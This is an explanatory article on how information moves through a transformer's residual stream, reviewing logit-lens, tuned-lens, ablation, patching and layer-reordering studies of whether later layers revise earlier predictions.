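# How information moves through a transformer's residual stream: revision and correction across layers

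## How the layers of a transformer share one running sum

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers or close variants. The network is a stack of layers, with one or two in the smallest research models and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. For each piece of text, it keeps one long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it without overwriting what is there. After the last layer, the list is the sum of the starting list and every layer's result.

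Because the layers of a transformer add to a shared sum, a later layer can strengthen an earlier result, cancel it, or shift the total toward a different answer. If each layer instead replaced the output of the layer below, one could trace how a model reaches an answer as a single chain of steps. Experiments are needed to determine how often later layers alter earlier results in these ways, and whether this amounts to a model rechecking its own intermediate results.

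### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on what precedes it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that gave the residual stream its current role in interpretability research, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". A lookup table called the embedding assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

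Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier position by how well the key there matches the query at the current position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix to bring it back to the width of the stream, and adds the result to the stream.

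The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. It expands the vector to a longer list, typically four times the stream's width, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something a person can name, such as "this word is plural".

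After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the current position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. One run from embedding to logits is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

### The running sum

Write h(l) for the residual stream after l layers, so that h(0) is the embedding. Barez and colleagues give the standard update in two steps:

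h′(l) = h(l) + attention(h(l))

h(l+1) = h′(l) + MLP(h′(l))

The MLP therefore works on a stream that already includes the attention output of its own layer. Put together, the two lines say h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP. Applying the rule again and again from the embedding up to the last layer L gives

h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and MLP contributions from every layer

where a contribution is the vector that one layer, head or MLP adds. The final state is literally a total, and one can ask of any item in it how much it added to a given logit. But the items are not independent of one another. The contribution of layer 7 is a function of the stream that layers 1 to 6 have built, so a change to layer 3 changes the terms that come after it as well.

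To see what addition can do, suppose the stream has only two numbers. The first is token A's score, and the second is token B's.

| Step | Contribution | Stream afterwards | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | A |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | B |
| Layer 2 | (0.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | A |

After layer 1, answer B leads A by 2 to 1. After layer 2, A leads B by 1.5 to 0.5. The lead changed without anything returning to layer 1 or any component comparing the two answers. The logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer, would show this switch.

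Real transformers also use normalization, which rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before each component reads it and again before the final readout. The stream itself stays unscaled. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of this operation folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a single scaling factor. The rescaled copy is therefore still a sum of contributions, but the factor depends on the whole stream. A contribution of a given length carries less weight when the total is longer, so a component can reduce the weight of all the other contributions by lengthening the total.

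### A shared channel of limited width

Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating the stream as a communication channel. On this view the stream does no processing of its own. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding the output of another matrix. Because both operations are linear (up to the scaling factor), any two layers have an implied direct connection, however far apart they are. Multiplying the matrix an early component writes with by the matrix a later one reads with gives what the researchers call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later component picks up what the early one wrote.

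An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the stream. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces (sets of directions) without interfering with each other, and a third head in a later layer can read from just one of them. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found features passing between layers through subspaces of very few dimensions, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

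Information stays in its subspace of the residual stream until a later component removes it, so the stream's dimensions act as a kind of memory. This memory is small relative to the number of neurons that share it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later MLPs. They also report hints that some components free up room by writing the negative of what they read.

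The same additive structure lets information reach the output by many routes. With two layers there are four: past both layers, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, and through both in turn. Each extra layer doubles the count. In a model without MLPs, with the attention weights held fixed, the logits are exactly a sum with one term per route. The shortest route runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding and can express only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

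In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues measured how much each kind of route reduced the prediction error. Single heads in the second layer mattered most, and routes through two heads in succession added little. Some of those second-layer heads still depend on the first layer, however, because they are induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the score of whatever followed it. To do so, it needs a first-layer head that has already marked each position with the identity of the token before it. The information an induction head copies takes a short route, but the choice of where to copy from depends on the first-layer head's output. After publication, the team found a software error in one diagram, and the corrected version showed more interaction between heads.

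The update equation holds for any standard transformer, but the exact split into routes does not carry over to full-sized models with MLPs. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its whole input, so its output is not the sum of the outputs it would give for each part separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

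### Where the design came from

Additive layers were a solution to a training problem in 2015, when networks with more than a few dozen layers trained badly. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) gave each layer learned gates that set how much of its input to transform and how much to carry through unchanged, an idea taken from the LSTM, an older recurrent network. With these gates, 100-layer networks trained well, and most values inside a trained 50-layer network stayed constant across many consecutive layers.

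Later that year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) dropped the gates in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Their residual network, or ResNet, computes y = F(x) + x, so a layer has to learn only the change it should make. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, a plain 34-layer network made more errors than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the connections that add x, the deeper network made fewer (25.0% against 27.9%). In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that if the only operation on the shortcut is addition, the state at any depth equals an earlier state plus the sum of all layer outputs in between. Transformers have the same running sum. When the researchers instead halved both the shortcut and the layer output at every step, the error of a 110-layer network on small images rose from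 6.6% to 12.4%.

These networks behaved in a way not expected from the usual picture of deep learning, in which each layer builds a more abstract representation from the last. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed single blocks (a block is a few layers with one shortcut around them) from a trained 110-layer ResNet and saw almost no loss of accuracy, whereas removing any layer from a network without shortcuts reduced it to guessing. They attributed this to the number of routes through the ResNet. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes, and deleting a block removes only half of them. They also found that most of the training signal in the 110-layer network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep.

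Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed a rival explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They objected that viewing a residual network as many shallow networks doesn't explain how a layer can keep working when its input changes. They argued that neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features. An early block gives a rough value and later blocks refine it, so losing one block reduces precision only slightly. In a 50-layer ResNet, over 5,000 images, they measured the difference between each block's output and the value the feature was converging to. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence on its own, since any running sum tends to get closer to its final value as fewer steps remain.

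Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a sharper form. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a block adds a small vector F(h) to the state h, then to a first approximation

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The last term is the dot product of the block's contribution with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When it is negative, the block has moved the state toward lower loss. Training therefore pushes each block to act like a small step of error reduction, applied to the network's state rather than its weights. In four image classifiers, the blocks did consistently move the state in a direction of lower loss, most clearly in the higher blocks. In some of the networks, the earliest blocks changed the state drastically rather than in small steps, and removing them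 severely damaged performance. The higher blocks mainly affected borderline images, those where a shift of less than 10 percentage points in probability would flip the classification, and the next block corrected many of the misclassified ones.

Applied to language models, this idea became the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer slightly improves a prediction already in the residual stream. The image experiments support it as a description of the average direction of the layers' updates, but they do not show that a layer detects and repairs mistakes. A block can lower the loss by adding new evidence or by undoing an earlier error, and the measurements of Jastrzębski and colleagues would look the same in either case.

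The single sum is still the standard design, but some recent models depart from it. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams. Learned weights combine the streams into one input for each layer, then distribute the layer's output among them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts the usual interpretability tools to such models. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified variant in which the streams do not mix directly between layers. Each stream in that variant is still a running sum.

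### What "loop" can mean

Within one forward pass of an ordinary transformer, information never travels back to an earlier layer, so a model can only revise a result in later layers. Layer 20 receives what layers 1 to 19 have added, but layer 5 receives nothing from layer 20. The same limit applies to attention. A head in layer 5 can draw on earlier token positions, but only on their streams as they stood after layer 4. A result that first appears at layer 20 is available only to layers 21 and above, at its own position and at later ones.

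Three different processes nevertheless go by the name. In revision within a pass, a later layer adds a vector that counteracts an earlier one, as in the two-number example, while the computation still runs from earlier layers to later ones. In re-entry through text, the model generates a token that becomes input to the next pass. Whatever the token expresses is then available to layer 1, so a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) can feed a late result to early layers. Repetition of layers happens in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times before each output token.

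Greff and colleagues noted early on that a residual network has the mathematical form of an unrolled recurrent network, which applies the same step repeatedly, except that each layer of an ordinary residual network has its own weights. When Jastrzębski and colleagues forced blocks to share weights without further precautions, performance suffered. The fact that a series of different layers can refine a result therefore doesn't guarantee that one layer applied repeatedly could do the same.

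### Cosine similarity, ablation and activation patching

Information in the residual stream is fairly easy to find, for instance by training a small classifier to detect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the presence of information does not prove that the model uses it. Most of the evidence on revision therefore comes from comparing contributions to the stream or interfering with them.

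Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-number example, the contributions of layers 1 and 2 have a cosine of −0.95, so layer 2 pushed in nearly the opposite direction to layer 1. The cosine is quick to compute, even for every pair of layers on millions of tokens. It doesn't show whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, or whether the cancellation affected the output, since a contribution can point in exactly the opposite direction and still be too short to matter.

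Ablation can distinguish some of these cases. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative one such as its average over many texts, and lets the rest of the network run. Suppose layer 2 in the example always adds (0.5, −1.5), whatever its input. Without layer 1, the final stream is (1.5, −1.5), and B's score drops by the full 2 points that layer 1 supplied. Now suppose instead that layer 2 increases the first number by half and reduces the second by three quarters. With layer 1 in place, it still adds (0.5, −1.5), so the cosine is the same. Without layer 1, it adds (0.5, 0) and the stream ends at (1.5, 0). B's score drops by only half a point, because layer 2 in this second network reacts to layer 1.

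The example also shows why the size of an ablation's effect can be hard to interpret. Layer 1's direct effect, the part of its influence on the logits that does not pass through any later component, is 2 points in both networks. Its total effect is 2 points in one and 0.5 in the other. A small drop after an ablation may therefore mean that the component did little, or that later components compensated for its absence. Deleting a contribution can also leave the stream in a state unlike any the later layers received in training, and some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from the loss of the component's information.

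Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run, or one layer, into another. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the common form with two prompts. On a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower the model answers "Paris". On a corrupted prompt, about the Colosseum for example, it does not. The experimenter reruns the corrupted prompt with one vector from the clean run in place and calculates how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns:

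effect = (P patched − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

If the probability is 0.8 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted one and 0.66 after the patch, the effect is 0.8. A value near 1 means that the patched vector was enough to restore the answer in that setting, but the component may only have passed along what earlier layers had computed. This is a concern when the patch replaces the whole residual stream at some layer, since the stream there holds every contribution made so far. The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, because a patch can reveal only information that differs between the two prompts.

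## Reading the model's prediction at every layer

A transformer normally applies its readout once, after the last layer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can also apply a readout earlier and see how the predicted token changes from layer to layer. These changes are often large, and they provide much of the evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis in language models. But the prediction can change for several reasons, and some predictions include information from the researcher's tool rather than the model.

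### Changing labels in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is an early report of revision between layers in BERT, a Google transformer that processes a whole sentence at once, with attention in both directions. Tenney et al. froze the model and trained small classifiers to extract eight kinds of linguistic information from its vectors. On average, the information became available in the order in which older language software computed it: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally which phrases refer to the same thing.

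Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the classifiers for the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. At later layers they identified it as the target of the verb, and then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. They later labelled "china today" as the name of a TV network, and then as the agent of the sentence.

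Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT revises low-level decisions using higher-level information. Their evidence for this is a handful of examples picked from sentences that a filter had marked as ambiguous. Each layer had its own classifier, with access to that layer and all earlier ones. A changed label may mean that BERT replaced a decision, or that it had not yet resolved the ambiguity at the earlier layer and the classifier defaulted to the most common label.

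### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist did without trained classifiers by using the model's own readout. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the logit lens, the subject is the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers per token. The method has three steps. Run a text through the model and save the residual stream after each layer. Normalize each saved vector and multiply it by the unembedding, which gives a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Then rank the tokens, or turn the logits into probabilities with softmax. In symbols,

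logit lens(h(l)) = unembedding × norm(h(l))

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if all layers after layer l added nothing to the residual stream.

The test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in the earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, both of which were wrong because the next word was "billion". At most positions, the final top token already ranked near the top by the middle layers. An exception came in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the text.

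A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the lens gives readable results on GPT-2. Addition tends to keep information in the same coordinates from one layer to the next, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading a computation over many layers in small steps. Both are tendencies, and other models turned out to follow them less closely.

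### The tuned lens

The logit lens gives poor results on several later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible continuation. Where the lens did give sensible words, it was biased. The researchers averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. With a bias this large, part of the change from layer to layer is only the bias shrinking, so we cannot treat the sequence of readouts as a prediction being updated on evidence.

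They traced the problem to two causes. The later layers' contributions do not average out to zero, so dropping them also removes a constant that the readout depends on. And the coordinates drift, so that the same information points in somewhat different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

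Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next word, the lens gains nothing from learning facts about language that the model lacks. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every depth. Its predictions moved smoothly toward the final output.

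To check that the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affect the lens's output. They then replaced the stream's value along each direction with its average and measured the change in the model's final prediction. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

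They also repeated the gradient measurement of Jastrzębski and colleagues on a language model, Pythia 6.9B. Each layer's contribution pointed toward lower loss at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, though random vectors of the same length would rarely exceed 0.0006. The hypothesis therefore holds as a statement about direction. But even a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of a contribution's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could serve other purposes, such as preparing features for later layers.

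A model's predictions can become less accurate in later layers. In one experiment, three models did a classification task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. Their accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The later layers presumably picked up the pattern in the false examples and replaced an answer that was more often right.

### Frequent words first

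Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed use of the tuned lens so far in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which proposes that language models "guess, then refine". They applied existing tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points as input. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

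At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens was the top readout more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent made up roughly 10% of top readouts in the early layers and about 40% at the end.

Gupta and colleagues counted how often the top token at a given layer differs from the final prediction. The model later replaced about 80% of the first layer's top tokens when they belonged to the most frequent group, and almost all of them when they were rare. Overall, 60–80% of early top tokens were replaced, and the share fell with depth. The researchers attribute this to the early layers having gathered little context. Without context, the best guess is a common word like "the".

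One of their examples lists the top tokens in Llama3-8B as it answers a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D:

| Layer (counted from 0) | Top token |
|---|---|
| 1 | we |
| 2 | The |
| 3 | Is |
| 4 | A |
| 6 | The |
| 9 | line break |
| 10 | ( |
| 12 | 110 |
| 21 to 24 | B |

The "A" at layer 4 is probably the article rather than the answer option, since "The" and "someone" are among the tokens ranked just below it. The top token changes often across the layers, but there is little sign of competition between answers. Up to layer 12, the readout consists of generic openings, punctuation and a stray number, and by layer 21 it shows the answer.

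The researchers tracked the rank of each permitted answer, averaged over many questions, on MMLU and three other multiple-choice tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt. The permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, then changed places with one another in the remaining layers. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B favored option A in the middle layers. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

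Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two stages using activation patching instead of the lens. They took the residual stream at the answer position while the model was judging a review's sentiment and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after a patch in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in the later layers. So the remaining layers can still collect the right set of options from the rest of the prompt, but only up to some depth. The experiment shows where in the layers the model chooses between two answer formats, but it doesn't test whether the later layers weigh the options against each other, which is how the researchers describe the second stage.

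To test fact recall, the researchers used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only those the model completed correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, a single-token answer first became the top prediction at around layer 15 on average. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New" is part of the text, "York" is easy to predict. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones, and the researchers have only a tentative explanation for this difference. In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

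### Falling loss and three phases

In a smaller experiment, *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word missing. They applied the logit lens after each layer and computed the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the idiom's true last word. The median cross-entropy fell at almost every layer, even for idioms the model got wrong, although for those it ended at a much higher value.

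The researchers also propose that slow or incomplete convergence is a sign of uncertainty. To test this, they measured convergence toward the model's own answer, since the true ending is unknown in practice. At the last layer, the cross-entropy averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A randomly chosen correct answer has a lower cross-entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. But that figure uses only the last layer, where the measure is just the model's confidence in its top token. The plots by layer show correct and wrong answers separating earlier, but Brothers and colleagues did not test whether the speed of convergence adds information beyond the final probability. As they note, the measure also misses confident mistakes and cannot distinguish an unsure model from a prompt with many good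 endings.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni divided the layers of newer models into three phases. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in which the learned map corrects the stream most strongly, then measured how much these directions overlap with those of the next layer. The overlap rises, levels off and then falls.

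In the first phase, about 20% of the layers, the share of positions where the tuned lens ranks the final token first rises from 20% to 35%. In the second phase, about 59% of the layers, it rises to around 56%. In the last 21%, the layers' contributions grow up to ten times longer. The plain logit lens finds the final token in about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3–10% in the second and 30–50% in the last. Most of the extra layers in the larger models of each family fall in the second phase. This agrees with other work on depth, which *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) summarizes as finding that later layers mainly refine the next-token distribution.

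Lombardo and colleagues call the middle phase "Hoisting Overriding" because, on their reading, one candidate rises by overriding the others. Their measurements can't confirm the overriding. They report that each layer's contribution is almost at right angles to the stream, but they took the absolute value of the cosine, so strengthening and cancelling look the same. Even with the sign included, a small cosine would not rule out cancelling. If the stream is the sum of 100 contributions of equal length, all at right angles to one another, a layer that fully cancels one of them has a cosine of only −0.1 with the total. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, without interventions.

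### Is a changing readout a revision?

The iterative inference hypothesis is a claim about how predictions improve with depth. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes the residual stream as refining representations instead of learning entirely new ones. Critics have pointed out that readouts would also improve if each layer built new representations. For example, an image classifier may detect edges in its first layers, then curves, then eyes, then faces. If researchers train a separate readout on each layer to name the object in the picture, the later readouts will do better because faces are more informative than edges, even though the first layers contain no preliminary answer for later layers to improve. Such a network would also be expected to produce the falling loss and the smooth tuned-lens curves.

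A fairer test is whether one readout works at many layers, which would suggest that the model keeps its prediction in a stable form. The logit lens is such a readout, and it works reasonably well on GPT-2. It also works well on Ouro, a looped model, though Ouro's training explicitly makes the end of each loop readable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro's output after the third of four loops already matches the final top token for 92% of tokens. On Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the logit lens fails until the last fifth of the layers. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers, and the loss rose only a little for neighbouring layers and more for distant ones. So the format of the information changes gradually. This is only weak support for refinement, because most of the stream passes through any one layer unchanged, and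 a readout would carry over to the next layer for that reason alone.

The lens may also predict an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and at some layer the stream contains "France" and "capital" but no component has yet looked up the city. The model's final output in such cases is usually "Paris", so a lens trained to match that output can learn to produce "Paris" too early. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, makes this argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He argues that a regression finds whatever correlates with the final output, including results that later layers have yet to compute.

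*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the paper Nanda was reviewing, reports that the tuned lens did tend to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, also uses one matrix per layer but doesn't fit it to the model's answers. Each matrix records how a tiny change in the stream at that layer alters the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. A change this small should not trigger the further processing that a regression picks up.

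In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. None of these tokens was a mistake. "Nine" changed to "seven" when the model subtracted 2, and "edly" then replaced "seven" because the model had to output the next piece of text. The flip rate counts changes in the top token, so it would not distinguish these steps from corrections.

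A similar concern applies to the frequent words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers. If the stream contains nothing useful, a trained lens can do no better than return the model's average output, which ranks a word like "the" first. The plain logit lens ranks these frequent words first in only a minority of cases in the early layers. Its top tokens there are mostly rare, which the researchers attribute to its known unreliability at that depth.

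Two checks tested whether the tuned lens itself favors common words. In the first, the average probability the lens gives each token matched the average in the final output, so the lens does not inflate common words. But a lens that extracted no information from a layer and output only the average probabilities would also pass. The second check retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. That result is harder to explain as a side effect of the lens's training, though it covers only one word.

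Even if the early prediction of "the" is real, later layers can replace it without correcting it. Suppose an early layer gives "the" a score of 2 and "Paris" a score of 0. In one network, the later layers add 5 to "Paris" and leave "the" unchanged, so the final scores are 5 for "Paris" and 2 for "the". In another, they add 3 to "Paris" and subtract 2 from "the", so the final scores are 3 and 0. Only the second network lowers the score of its early prediction. But softmax depends only on the difference between scores, which is 3 in both networks, so they assign the same probabilities and a lens shows the same switch from "the" to "Paris". The raw scores would distinguish the two networks, but they wouldn't show whether the subtraction was a response to the early prediction or something the later layers do on every input.

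Testing whether later layers refine a prediction or only build new features requires changing the prediction. An experimenter could add a wrong candidate to the stream after an early layer and compare the later layers' contributions with and without it. If those layers only build new features, their contributions should hardly change, and the wrong candidate should keep its strength to the end. If they refine a prediction, their contributions should shift to oppose the added candidate, and should do so more when it is wrong than when it is right. Otherwise, the layers might just be damping any large signal.

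Belrose and colleagues ran a similar experiment. In a small Pythia model, they replaced the part of the stream that the lens relies on most with the same part from a different text, then compared how the lens's readout and the model's final output changed. The two changes agreed less at early layers than at later ones, so the lens is least reliable as a guide to the model's behaviour at the early layers, where the guessing supposedly happens. But the comparison covered only the direction of the changes, and their size would be needed to tell whether later layers had weakened the inserted guess.

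## Deleting, swapping and skipping layers

If each layer makes a small improvement to a prediction already in the residual stream, a model should still work after losing almost any layer, and the order of the layers should matter little. If the layers instead carry out the steps of a fixed procedure, deleting one or changing the order should ruin the result. Researchers have deleted and reordered layers in trained models, mostly without retraining them.

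A little algebra shows what a swap tests. Let f₁ and f₂ be the functions by which two neighbouring layers compute their contributions. In the normal order, the stream after both layers is

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

and in the swapped order it is

h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

After two layers are swapped, both still contribute, but the one that now runs first no longer has the other's contribution in its input. If neither layer's output depends on what the other added, the sum is the same in either order. So when a model tolerates a swap, the two layers probably depend very little on each other. That is consistent with layers making many small, independent adjustments. It is poor evidence that the later layer corrects the earlier one's errors, because a correction has to come after the error.

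### One layer at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn, so the stream passed that point unchanged, and in separate runs swapped each layer with the next. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of varied text. Away from the first and last layers, 72–95% of the top predictions stayed the same, and swapping layers did less harm than deleting them.

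Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. The output probabilities spread thinly over the vocabulary instead of concentrating on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts vectors from the lookup table into the form the other layers use.

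From these results and a set of further measurements, they propose that a forward pass has four stages:

- **Detokenization.** Early layers join fragments into words and names. Attention there falls mostly on the few preceding tokens and becomes less local with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B gathers information from the pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", at its last piece.
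- **Feature engineering.** Up to about the middle, layers build features that depend on context. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows no confident next token.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From the midpoint on, MLPs contain more and more "prediction neurons", which raise the logits of particular tokens. Their density peaks at about 85% of the depth, and the logit lens approaches the final output fastest as they become common. A group of these neurons indicated whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any one of them did.
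- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs' contributions grow. When the researchers ran a block of five late layers twice, the output probabilities became more concentrated.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries are approximate, two stages can overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They suggest that the models are robust because the residual stream offers many routes to the same output, as Veit and colleagues argued for image networks. Self-repair by later layers could also explain the robustness, and a deletion test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

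### Rearranging the middle of the network

Swapping two neighbouring layers is a mild test of whether order matters, because it reverses only one of the 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, keeping a few layers at each end of Llama 2 and BERT in place and rearranging everything between them. The table lists their changes from most to least damaging, averaged over several benchmarks.

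| Change to the middle layers | What the model loses |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | The differences between layers |
| Skip them | All their contributions |
| Run them side by side on the same input and average the results | Each layer's access to the others' contributions |
| Run them in reverse order | The learned order |
| Run them in random order | Part of the learned order |
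| Run them side by side three times, feeding the average back in | Access to the others' contributions on the first round only |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than skipping them, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushed the stream away from the range of values that the layers share. *No Free Swap* (2026) directly compared exchanging the positions of two layers with replacing one with the other. Exchanging them disturbed the output no more than replacement in every case tested, so whether two layers count as redundant depends on the test.

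Reversing or shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so a layer can add something useful even when its input comes from a different layer than usual. Random order did less damage than reverse order, as expected if order matters somewhat, because shuffling keeps about half of the pairs of layers in their original relative order.

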